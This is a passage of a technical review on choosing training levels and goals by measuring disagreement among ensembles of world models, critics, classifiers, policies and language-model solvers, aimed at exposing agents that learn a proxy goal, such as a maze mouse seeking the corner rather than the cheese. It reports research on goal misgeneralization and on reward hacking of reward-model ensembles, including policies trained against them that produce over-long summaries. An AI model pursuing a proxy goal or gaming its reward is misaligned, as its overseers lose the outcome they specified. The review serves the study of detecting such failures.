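|---|---|---|---|
| Push coloured blocks to their places | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| The same with the places reversed | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Walk on rough terrain | 749 | 792 | 818 |
| One-legged robot: stand on rough terrain | 662 | 657 | 640 |

WAKER beat random choice on nearly every task and also reduced the world model's worst prediction errors. A variant that favoured environments where disagreement was falling fastest did slightly worse overall. These results depended on an exploration policy that sought out disagreement. When the agent explored at random, it scored close to zero on both block-sorting tasks in the table, however the system chose the environments. A mouse that always heads for the corner would also explore poorly, because it never tries the squares where the reward might be.

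### A scheduler from 2026

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheduler for robot control. The scheduler chooses among environments paired with tasks, such as opening a drawer, whereas the other systems choose among layouts. Five models predict the next internal state from each stored state and action. The score is the trace of the covariance of their predictions, which is the sum of the variances of the predicted numbers. If the state has two numbers with variances of 0.04 and 0.01, the score is 0.05.

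The scheduler rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then applies *Boltzmann sampling*:

P(i) = exp(dᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ/τ)

Here dᵢ is the rescaled score, and the temperature τ is 0.1. Three environments with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would get probabilities of 0.00005, 0.007 and 0.993. Because 30 per cent of choices are random, the actual probabilities are about 0.100, 0.105 and 0.795. The random share matters because rescaling hides the size of the differences. Raw scores of 0.0100, 0.0101 and 0.0102 would produce the same probabilities, even though the models disagree almost equally in all three environments.

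Feng and colleagues give this procedure in their appendix. Their main text describes another version, which adds the model's error in predicting reward and always picks the highest-scoring environment. It is unclear which version produced the results.

The evidence for the scheduler is weak. The main single-task comparisons did not use it. In the one ablation that tested it, random order lowered performance, more on new tasks than in single-task learning. The researchers report this only in a bar chart. They did not compare disagreement with regret or novelty, or vary the random share, so the gain might come from any reasonable ordering. WAKER's results are better evidence that disagreement is useful for choosing environments, but neither system was tested with a proxy goal.

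### Same dynamics, different reward

Suppose two mazes have the same walls and start square, but the cheese is in the corner of one and the middle of the other. Every move has the same effect in both. If the state records only the mouse and the walls, and the mouse takes the same route to the corner in both mazes, the models make the same predictions and errors, so neither prediction error nor disagreement can distinguish the mazes. Similarly, in Keys and Chests, a model can learn exactly how keys and chests work while the mouse continues to collect too many keys.

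The bound of Rigter and colleagues doesn't help, because it assumes a policy that is optimal in the model for the intended reward. A corner-seeking mouse doesn't have such a policy, so its regret can be 0.98 even with a perfect model. WAKER avoids this problem by giving the agent the right reward for each task after a reward-free curriculum. In its experiments, one such curriculum served two block-sorting tasks that differ only in where the blocks belong.

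If a model predicts images, the cheese itself could affect its prediction error. In TRACED's mazes, a goal in an unexpected place adds to the error when it comes into view, but so does an unexpected wall. In the corner maze, the cheese is easy to predict because the mouse sees it from the start and it doesn't move. If the mouse then waits in the empty corner until time runs out, those steps are also easy to predict, so they would lower TRACED's average error, though they could raise CENIE's novelty score.

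The reward-prediction error in the main text of Feng and colleagues could separate the two mazes. If the model has learned to predict a reward in the corner, the error would be large when the mouse arrives there on the distinguishing level. A maze with both the cheese and the corner walled off would produce no such error, because the mouse would never reach the corner. However, this part of the score depends on reward, and it would miss the distinguishing level if the model had correctly learned that the reward comes from the cheese but the mouse still ran to the corner.

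## Disagreement among critics and classifiers

Models that predict movement cannot distinguish two mazes that differ only in where the reward is. Critics predict future reward, so several critics might disagree about such mazes. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) introduced Value Disagreement Sampling (VDS), which uses disagreement among critics to choose the goals an agent practises, not the levels.

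The agent receives a goal g as part of its input, such as a position in a maze or an angle for a block in a robot hand. It gets a reward of 0 on each step when it is close enough to the goal and −1 on every other step. Each critic is a Q-function, Q(s, a, g), which predicts the return from taking action a in state s when the goal is g.

1. The algorithm draws a set of candidate goals uniformly at random.
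2. For each goal, it computes δ(g), the standard deviation of the critics' predictions.
3. It picks a goal with probability f(δ(g)) / Σ f(δ(g′)), where the sum runs over the candidates and f is a chosen function.
4. The agent attempts the goal, and the algorithm stores the experience.
5. Each critic trains on its own random batches of stored experience, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy.

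The main experiments used three critics and left the spread unchanged, so f(δ) = δ.

The critics all learn to predict the same high return for goals the agent reliably reaches, and the same low return for goals so far out of reach that every attempt fails. Their predictions differ more for goals in between, which the agent sometimes reaches through a random exploratory action, because the evidence about these goals is mixed.

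Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and we ignore discounting. Three critics predict returns of −4, −5 and −6 for an easy goal, −48, −49 and −50 for an unreachable goal, and −20, −30 and −40 for a goal at the edge of the agent's ability. The standard deviations are 0.82, 0.82 and 8.16. The table shows the resulting probabilities for the four functions that Zhang and colleagues tried.

| f(δ) | Easy goal | Goal at the edge | Goal out of reach |
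|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.083 |
| δ² | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| tanh(δ) | 0.287 | 0.426 | 0.287 |
| exp(δ) | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The probabilities differ a lot here, but in the maze experiments the choice of function made little difference to learning. Ten critics also did no better than three.

Zhang and colleagues tested VDS on 18 tasks: 13 with a simulated robot arm or hand, three mazes, and two with the four-legged Ant. On the first 16, they compared it with uniform goal selection and with three methods that favour goals on which the agent's results are changing. Over five runs each, VDS needed less experience than the alternatives on most of these tasks, although uniform selection was competitive on some. On the Ant tasks, it learned faster than GoalGAN, which trains a network to generate goals of intermediate difficulty. These results show faster skill learning,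 but none of the tasks included a proxy goal.

Disagreement is a weaker guide when there are many directions to explore. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of choosing goals in random mazes with two to six dimensions. One rule, which added the critics' spread to their average prediction, worked in two dimensions but consistently failed above three. The paper's own method also favoured goals that the critics predicted were close to a specified target, and it solved mazes with up to six dimensions. Levels can differ in far more than six ways, and a teacher that doesn't know the proxy goal has no such target.

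### An agent that has to infer its goal

In both systems, the agent is told its goal, so if it fails to reach a given square, it probably lacks the skill. In the corner maze, the mouse's input doesn't identify the cheese as the goal. The mouse has to infer this from reward, which rarely distinguishes the cheese from the corner. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this problem *goal-environment ambiguity*.

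On a distinguishing level, critics that train on the mouse's failed runs to the corner will all correctly predict a return of 0. VDS would take their agreement as a sign that the level is out of reach, although the mouse has the skill to get to the cheese. The regret estimators miss the level for much the same reason.

Critics that have never trained on a distinguishing level have to extrapolate from corner mazes. Suppose one critic has learned to predict return from the distance to the cheese and another from the distance to the corner. If the cheese is 20 steps away and the corner 5, they predict returns of about 0.981 and 0.996, with a standard deviation of only 0.007. If two critics predict 0.3 and 0.9 for an ordinary maze, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the teacher would choose the ordinary maze.

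The spread is tiny because both critics predict success and differ only about how long it will take. A more direct test is to classify whether a particular state earns a reward. When the mouse is in an empty corner, a classifier that has learned "corner" would predict a reward, while one that has learned "cheese" would not.

### When all the models make the same mistake

The main objection to using an ensemble to find distinguishing levels is that the critics could easily learn the same goal, unlike the two in the example. They train on the same levels and usually differ only in their random starting weights and batches. If the corner is easier to learn than the cheese, every critic may rely on the corner. They will then agree on the distinguishing levels, and the ensemble will not find them.

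Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for this effect. Their subject is language models that judge answers, but the algebra also applies to critics. Suppose each of J models has an error c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and uⱼ is independent for each model. Then:

Expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Variance of the average model's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

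With five models, Var(c) = 0.16 and Var(u) = 0.01, the expected disagreement is 0.008, while the error variance is 0.162. Adding more models barely reduces the error, because all the models share c. No calculation on the models' outputs can reveal c, because the outputs would be identical if the true value were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount.

The models in an ensemble can share a strong bias. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained classifiers on pictures in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, then tested them on all four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8 per cent on its worst combination. Using labelled test pictures to choose the better of the two models raised this only to 36.0 per cent, which suggests that neither had learned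 to recognise the birds independently of the background.

In CoinRun, a trained agent may not register the coin, which is the feature that matters. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, repeated the experiment with the moved coin, but let the agent ask an expert for the next action whenever it was uncertain about its own. It rarely asked for help at the moved coin and asked most often after reaching the empty right-hand wall. Asking at random moments worked better than asking based on any of the five uncertainty measures.

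The researchers then trained a helper on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. When the helper received the raw image, it called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time with the coin present and never without it. When it received only the agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it. Trinh and colleagues concluded that these features did not represent the coin. Critics that shared the features therefore could not disagree about the coin.

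Uncertainty at the empty wall comes too late to help the agent collect the coin, but the teacher scores a level after the rollout ends, so it could still use that uncertainty to select the level for replay. Trinh and colleagues studied one agent's uncertainty, so their results don't show whether several agents or critics would disagree at the wall.

Giving the models more varied starting points helps to some extent. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built an ensemble from copies of one pretrained language model, each with a random final layer and a different random sample of the training data. As Afrin and Shihab note, selecting examples to label by the ensemble's uncertainty was no better than selecting them at random.

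In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. When two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Even so, they all shared some errors, and training a language model against such an ensemble still produced summaries that were too long.

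### Training models to disagree

The main reply to the objection is to train classifiers to disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn's DivDis trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled data and differ elsewhere. In their running example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and both would label every training picture correctly. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to tell which is right.

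DivDis works in five steps.

1. It trains one network with several output layers, or *heads*, each of which acts as a separate classifier.
2. An ordinary classification loss penalises each head for errors on the labelled pictures.
3. A second loss penalises each pair of heads for giving statistically dependent answers on a separate pool of unlabelled pictures.
4. An optional third loss keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, such as half cows and half camels.
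5. After training, the method finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, asks for their labels and keeps the most accurate head.

The loss in step 3 is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers, y₁ and y₂:

MI = Σ p(y₁, y₂) · log [ p(y₁, y₂) / ( p(y₁) · p(y₂) ) ]

It measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. With two equally common answers and logarithms to base 2, the possible cases are:

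| Answers on the unlabelled pool | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| The heads always agree | 1 bit |
| The heads always give opposite answers | 1 bit |
| The answers are independent | 0 bits |
| One head gives the same answer every time | 0 bits |

Rewarding disagreement alone would favour heads that always give opposite answers, even though both could be using the background. Mutual information penalises constant opposition as heavily as complete agreement. Without step 4, a head could avoid this penalty by predicting "cow" for every unlabelled picture, as the last row shows.

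On the bird photographs, DivDis scored 82.4 per cent on the worst combination, compared with 36.0 per cent for the ordinary ensemble with the same kind of selection. Each training step took about twice as much computation as in ordinary training because the network also had to process the unlabelled pictures.

On a less extreme version of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, DivDis scored 55.0 per cent on the worst group, compared with 81.1 per cent for the best competing method. That method used information about the groups to tune its settings, and scored 40.6 per cent without it.

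### Using the loss for exploration

Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Diversify & Conquer*, brought this loss into reinforcement learning. Their system, D2C, receives a few examples of desired outcomes, such as positions in a maze, and no external reward. It trains two classifier heads to judge whether a state s matches a goal g:

Loss = error on visited states, labelled 0 + error on the goal with a little noise, labelled 1 + κ · MI on random states

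κ sets the weight of disagreement in the loss. The random states come from a uniform distribution over the whole range of possible states, including places the agent has never visited. The designer has to know the limits of this range but not the positions of the walls.

D2C averages the two heads' outputs. The average is near 0 in visited places and near 1 at the goal. In unexplored places, one head tends to output 0 and the other 1, so the average is about 0.5. D2C uses the average as a reward that encourages the agent to leave familiar areas, and also to help select intermediate goals. For each desired outcome, D2C picks a visited state that the classifiers rate as most similar to it. It chooses these states jointly, so the intermediate goals do not all cluster around the first outcome the agent finds.

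Cho, Lee and Kim tested D2C in three point mazes, an Ant maze and two robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. D2C was the only method that reached the desired outcomes quickly and consistently in all six tasks. The six other methods included VDS and prioritized level replay, and some of them never succeeded on certain tasks. A run took one to two days on one graphics processor.

The comparison with VDS doesn't isolate the effect of training for disagreement, because D2C also had examples of the desired outcomes to guide it and a denser reward, both of which VDS lacked. Removing the denser reward hurt D2C in tasks with complex movement, and removing the intermediate goals hurt it in complex mazes. Changing the number of heads or the weight κ had little effect except at extreme values.

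D2C also uses disagreement for a different purpose from DivDis. Its heads disagree about which places the agent has explored, and the examples already specify the goal. So the experiments show that the loss can work inside a reinforcement-learning system, but not that it can separate an intended goal from a proxy. The researchers expect the method to have difficulty with images because it adds small amounts of noise to the goal.

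### Two candidate goals in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied diversification directly to a proxy goal in *CoinRun*. They first trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. A second agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, used the second agent's images to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at an example of each and chose the one for reaching the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

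| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule: move right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, using the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, using the candidate that the person chose | 71.70% |

These figures come from 50,000 test levels. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. This is evidence about the learned goal, and VDS and D2C provide none. The evidence is limited because ACE is proprietary and the paper doesn't give its diversification loss. The ACE agent also had extra practice on levels with moved coins, and no control agent had the same practice with a different reward.

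More recent work on ambiguous rewards often leaves the diversity of the ensemble to chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses several Q-functions that differ in their random starting weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses ten reward models and chooses what to ask about next by measuring how much they disagree about which of two imagined trajectories is better.

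Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, add a fixed random network to each head to keep the heads different. Their method, HyRe, then weights the heads in proportion to exp(−loss) on a few labelled examples. Three heads with 0, 1 and 3 errors would get weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. This improved reward models for language with as few as five labelled comparisons per target. But the researchers warn that the heads can still collapse into similar functions, and reweighting can't recover a goal that no head has learned.

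### What diversification requires

To separate two goals, a diversification loss needs a pool of unlabelled situations in which they conflict. For the mouse, these could be snapshots of it standing in an empty corner or on cheese elsewhere. Suppose each goal rewards half of the snapshots in the pool. The mutual information between a "cheese" head and a "corner" head can then fall from 1 bit to 0 if the goals conflict on half of the pool, but only to 0.92 if they conflict on 1 per cent. In the latter case, the heads could lower it just as much by disagreeing about some other rare feature, such as an odd arrangement of walls.

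Following D2C, a designer could build the pool by placing the mouse and cheese anywhere in the maze with equal probability. But as with ACCEL's unrestricted edits, the designer has to either know that the cheese's position matters or happen to vary it.

The method also needs the true reward in some of those situations, to determine which head is right. Labels provided it in the photograph experiments, and a person provided it in CoinRun. Level selection may not need an extra source, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the simulator gives the correct reward on every level. A teacher could score each new level by how much the heads disagree about its states and replay the levels with the highest scores.

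Such a teacher might drop the distinguishing levels too early. After a few visits to an empty corner, every head would predict no reward there, and their disagreement would disappear. The mouse's policy might take much longer to change, since domain randomization needed about one distinguishing level in ten to correct it. The teacher would therefore need another signal, such as a regret score, to keep replaying these levels after the heads agreed. Armstrong and colleagues avoided the problem by using the chosen candidate as the reward for further training.

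A related method selects environments by how costly the uncertainty about the goal would be. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. They choose each new environment θ by solving:

max over θ of min over π of E[ V*(θ; R) − V(π, θ; R) ]

The average is over the reward functions R that remain plausible, and V* is the best possible return under R. The method searches for an environment where even the best compromise policy does badly on average. The expert then demonstrates the task there, which helps rule out some of these reward functions.

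Suppose "cheese" and "corner" are equally plausible goals, each gives a reward of about 1, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either. If the cheese is in the corner, one policy satisfies both goals and the score is 0. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse has to give up one goal and the score is about 0.5. If walls seal off the cheese, the mouse can go to the corner without giving anything up, and the score is again 0. Unlike novelty, this score would therefore favour the maze that distinguishes the two goals over the one with unreachable cheese.

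Kleine Buening and colleagues found that choosing environments this way produced reward functions that held up better when the environment changed. They tested the method in mazes and simulated robot tasks, but not with a proxy goal. In small problems, it samples many reward functions that fit the demonstrations, so it doesn't depend on several networks happening to learn different goals. This sampling takes too much computation in larger problems, so the researchers instead use a neural network and build a substitute for the full distribution from individual reward estimates. If all those estimates favoured the corner, the shared-bias problem would return.

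## Disagreement among policies

Besides comparing the predictions of critics or classifiers, a teacher can run several complete policies on the same level and compare what they do. If one mouse goes to the cheese and another goes to the empty corner, the level has revealed that they have different goals. But if the second mouse gets stuck in a dead end instead, the two may differ only in how well they navigate. To find distinguishing levels, a teacher therefore needs a signal that responds to *goal disagreement* and not just to *skill disagreement*.

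### Ranking a population of agents

The idea of judging levels by a population of agents comes from research on open-ended learning, where a program keeps inventing new levels and training agents to solve them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built such a program for a simulated two-legged robot. POET starts with flat ground and gives each level its own agent. It then repeats three tasks:

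1. It makes random changes to the parameters of existing levels, such as stump height and gap width, to produce new ones.
2. It trains each agent on its own level.
3. It tries agents on each other's levels, and replaces a level's agent if another one does better there.

A new level has to pass a difficulty check, in which a copy of the parent level's agent must score between 50 and 300. POET then ranks the remaining candidates by novelty, which is the average distance from a level's parameters e(θ) to those of its five nearest neighbours among current and past levels:

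Novelty(θ) = (1/5) · Σⱼ ‖e(θ) − e(θⱼ)‖

POET's agents solved levels that direct training could not. On three of these levels, the best of five direct training runs scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed to count as solved. The directly trained agents learned to stop in front of the obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling. When agents were not moved between levels, POET solved none of the hardest class of levels. Each of the three main runs took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours.

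*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) compares levels by how they rank the agents instead of by the levels' parameters. The system runs every current and past agent on each level and records the scores. It clips very low and very high scores so that differences among complete failures or easy successes don't count. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two levels is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

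Suppose one of three agents walks with a leg raised. The researchers use this gait as an example, but the scores here are invented.

| Agent | Score on flat ground | Rank value | Score among stumps | Rank value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast walker | 280 | 0.5 | 60 | −0.5 |
| Slow walker | 220 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Walker with one leg raised | 150 | −0.5 | 240 | 0.5 |

The distance is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41, the largest possible with three agents. If the other level had been rough ground where the agents scored 180, 120 and 70, their order would have been the same as on flat ground. The distance would then be 0, even though the rough level is harder.

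If the agents all behaved alike and differed only in skill, a harder level would lower their scores but leave their ranking unchanged. When the ranking reverses, some behavior must help on one level and hurt on the other. Here, raising the leg wastes energy on flat ground but lets the agent clear the stumps.

A reversal doesn't show that the agents have different goals. All of POET's agents earn reward for moving forward without falling, so their different gaits reflect different skills. Different goals can also reorder a population, but ranks alone can't show whether goals or skills are the cause, because a mouse waiting in the wrong corner and a mouse lost in a dead end both earn 0.

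A difficulty check like POET's could also reject a distinguishing level before its novelty is considered. A copy of a corner-seeking parent would get no reward on that level, even if another agent in the population could reach the cheese.

### What the ranks gained and what they cost

On the original obstacle courses, the rank measure led to levels as varied and difficult as those found with parameter distance, but it needed 82 per cent more training steps. Its advantage is that it needs no list of relevant features. Wang and colleagues used it with a new generator that had no obvious set of parameters to compare, a small neural network that draws the shape of the ground.

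With the new generator, the rank measure and a rule for moving agents that needs less computation, the system was still producing new solvable levels after 60,000 iterations. The original POET had levelled off at about 20,000. Because several parts changed at once, and the researchers attribute the original's stagnation to its limited range of obstacles, this comparison is not evidence that ranking agents finds better levels than measuring parameter distance.

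A full run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 cores, or about 216,000 core-hours. Most of its agents were specialists that did poorly on other agents' levels, including earlier and often easier ones. The experiments don't show how well a single student would transfer after training on all of these levels, or which goal it would learn.

### Language models that give different answers

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) uses disagreement to generate mathematics questions for language models. It builds on R-Zero, in which one model, the Challenger, writes questions and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If p̂ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the Challenger's reward is min(p̂, 1 − p̂), minus a penalty for repetitive questions.

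The reward is highest when the Solver gives its most common answer half the time. It is zero when the Solver always gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Learnability similarly fails to detect the problem when a mouse always runs to the corner.

Selvendran and Zhang ask three solvers to answer each question ten times. They take each solver's most common answer and add a term for how much these three answers differ:

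Reward = min(p̂, 1 − p̂) + w · H / log 3 − repetition penalty

p̂ is the fraction of all 30 attempts that gave the most common answer, and w is 0.5. H is the entropy of the three chosen answers, −Σ q log q, where q is the fraction of solvers that chose each answer. The table shows the formula's value for several cases, without the repetition penalty.

| Answers to a question | p̂ | Uncertainty | Disagreement | Reward |
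|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three solvers always answer A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each solver answers A six times and B four times | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Two solvers always answer A, and one always answers B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Each solver always gives a different answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Each solver guesses, with a different favourite that it gives three times | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 |

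The disagreement term gives a higher reward to a question on which all three solvers guess than to one on which they are all undecided between the same two answers. It doesn't depend on whether any answer is right, so it can reward a question that is too hard or has no sensible answer.

Two of the three solvers are the same trained Qwen3-4B model, run with different amounts of randomness. They share any bias the model has learned, so the shared-bias objection applies to this ensemble. The third solver, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, comes from a different model family. Selvendran and Zhang did not test how much of the disagreement came from the different model and how much from random sampling.

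| Benchmark | R-Zero | With disagreement | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.20% | 60.40% | +1.20 |
| AMC | 44.38% | 45.70% | +1.32 |
| Olympiad | 29.48% | 30.96% | +1.48 |
| GSM8K (easier word problems) | 89.99% | 89.39% | −0.60 |

The new method gained an average of 1.34 points on the three competition benchmarks but used about three times the processor time. It also had an advantage in the comparison, because its Challenger had one more round of training than the baseline's. The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance could explain some of these small differences.

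During Challenger training, average disagreement rose from 0.609 to 0.718 over eight batches, while uncertainty stayed near 0.20. Selvendran and Zhang take this as a sign that disagreement provides information that a single solver's uncertainty does not. However, the logged uncertainty pools all three solvers' answers, so it doesn't show what a single solver's uncertainty would have been.

High disagreement combined with an uncertainty of 0.20 could also mean that many questions produced scattered guesses, which would be less welcome. If the solvers disagreed but each was consistent, uncertainty would be about 0.33, as in the table. The averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the paper doesn't report how many of the answers were correct.

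Selvendran and Zhang caution that they ran only one iteration with the new reward, so they don't know whether disagreement would stay useful over several. In R-Zero itself, performance declined after the third iteration.

### Varied mistakes by one model

Disagreement can occur within a single model, which can give different answers when it attempts a problem repeatedly. In *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers from Qwen3-8B for each problem in a set of competition problems. They then trained the model on separate mathematics problems and tested it again. They defined error diversity as the number of distinct wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers. For example, twenty wrong answers with four distinct values would score 0.2.

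In one problem, the task is to add up all the radii at which a circle touches a parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Of the 32 attempts, nine kept only the 9, four kept only the 41, and six allowed a negative radius that cancelled the positive one to give 0. In comparisons made by another language model, pairs of failed attempts with the same wrong answer usually shared the same underlying error, much more often than pairs with different answers.

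Liu and colleagues divided the problems that the model sometimes got wrong into four equal groups by how varied its errors were. After training, performance improved more often on problems with more varied errors. In the most varied group, it improved on about 80 per cent of problems.

Part of this trend could come from the measure itself. A problem with only one wrong answer in 32 attempts has a diversity of 1, and the model was already close to solving it every time. But the trend also held for problems that the model had failed on all 32 attempts, where this explanation doesn't apply.

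These were test problems, so the result shows where the model improved after practising on other problems. It doesn't directly show which problems a teacher should choose for training. Liu and colleagues used the finding to change the penalties for wrong answers, not to select problems. Their method, EDAS, adjusts the penalty for each wrong answer by:

Adjustment = 0.4 · S · (I − H) / ln n

S is the average size of the original penalties and n is the number of wrong answers. I is −ln of the share of wrong answers that match this one, and H is the average of I. Suppose six of eight wrong answers are 9, two are 41, and all eight start with equal penalties. The penalty for answering 9 would grow by about 5 per cent, and the penalty for answering 41 would shrink by about 16 per cent. This keeps the model from settling on one mistake. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the method raised Qwen3-8B's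 average score from 47.8 to 54.1.

In the corner maze, selecting for varied errors could make matters worse, because the teacher would favour levels where the student lacks skill over levels where it skilfully pursues the wrong goal. A mouse that competently pursues the proxy goal makes the same mistake every time, so its 32 failures on a distinguishing level would have a diversity of only 1/32, whereas a mouse that gets lost would fail in many different places.

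EDAS adds a penalty when all the wrong answers are identical. But in its most successful version, the training algorithm discards any group of attempts that contains no correct answer, so the corner-seeking mouse would get no correction if it never reached the cheese.

### Do separately trained policies have different goals?

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* provides the most direct evidence. The researchers trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of 3 million steps, and others had a second stage with a different object. In some cases, the mazes also contained a distractor that gave no reward during training.

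An agent trained only on red crosses could learn to seek red things, crosses or both, much as the mouse could learn to seek cheese or the corner. The researchers tested this with mazes that contained two objects, such as a red diamond and a blue cross. They ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first or whether it ran out of time.

They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that chess uses to rate players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, then:

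P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points gives a probability of 0.76. The researchers set the score for "neither object" to 0, so the agent is more likely to ignore an object with a negative score until time runs out than to reach it. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. The agents' choices were therefore consistent enough to describe as preferences.

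Those preferences varied with the object used in training. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Across all the agents, shape usually mattered more than colour.

The order of training also mattered when the two goals had a feature in common. A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why. In this version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. All colour and shape values start at 0, and each stage of training raises the goal object's value to 1 by adding equally to both of its features.

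| Training order | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After training on red diamonds, red is already worth 0.5, so the red cross needs only another 0.5, and the cross shape gets half of that. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, each feature would end at 0.5 in either order. The experiments showed the same pattern, with strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature. But these effects explained a fairly small part of the variation. A model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model, while a model that used only the last stage did much worse.

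So policies with different training histories can have different goals, but this doesn't establish that the members of an ordinary ensemble would. The researchers trained each agent with only one random seed, so they could not measure how much goals vary between otherwise identical runs.

Goals may vary little between policies. Using training history alone, the full model predicted which object an agent would choose in 79 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers counted episodes in which the agent reached neither object. If training history largely determines the goal, several mice trained on the same corner mazes will probably all go to the corner. A designer could try to vary the goals by giving each mouse a different curriculum, but the curricula would have to favour different features. If the cheese is always in the corner, changing the order of the mazes may not change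 the goal.

### Separating goals from skill

The study of sequential training is the only one of these experiments that can largely separate the two kinds of disagreement. Its mazes had no sealed-off squares, so an agent could always reach either object, and the researchers recorded where the agent went as well as how much reward it earned. If one agent reliably reaches the red diamond and another reliably reaches the blue cross, both can navigate, and they differ in their goals. Episodes in which the agent reaches neither object are harder to interpret, but the researchers counted them separately.

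Enhanced POET's ranks cannot make this separation because they are based only on scores. The language-model experiments compare final answers from models given the same task, so a different answer most likely reflects a different mistake or bias.

A teacher could use the sequential study's method by running several mice on each new level and recording where each one ends up. If some reached the cheese and others the corner, that would show goal disagreement, while a mouse wandering in a dead end would show a lack of skill. But, as with DIVA's features, the designer would have to list the relevant destinations in advance.

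Comparing the mice's occupancy distributions on the same level would not require a list, but it would give a high score to a maze with two equally good routes to the same cheese if different mice took different routes. Comparing only the last few steps of each episode would reduce this problem, since both routes end at the cheese.

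## One maze scored by every signal

No published experiment has scored the same distinguishing level with all of these signals, so we made up a maze small enough to work through by hand and calculated the scores ourselves. They illustrate how the formulas behave and are not experimental results.

The grid has five rows and five columns, with (1,1) as the top-left corner. The mouse starts in the centre, at (3,3), and has learned to go to the corner.

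| Level | Walls | Cheese | The mouse's moves | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | (1,1) | Up, up, left, left | 1 |
| A′ | One, at (2,3) | (1,1) | Left, left, up, up | 1 |
| B | None | (5,5) | Up, up, left, left | 0 |

B is the distinguishing level and A′ is a harmless variation on A, so a signal that helps with goals should score B above A′. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore discounting and end each path when the mouse reaches the corner. Each path then has four moves and covers five squares, including the start.

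### Regret and its estimates

Suppose the mouse has never reached the cheese on B, and the critic expects a reward of 1 at the corner on every level.

| Score | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest return minus latest return | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same with absolute values instead of clipping | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MaxMC | 0 | 0 | −1 |

On B, the highest and latest returns are both 0, so their difference is 0.

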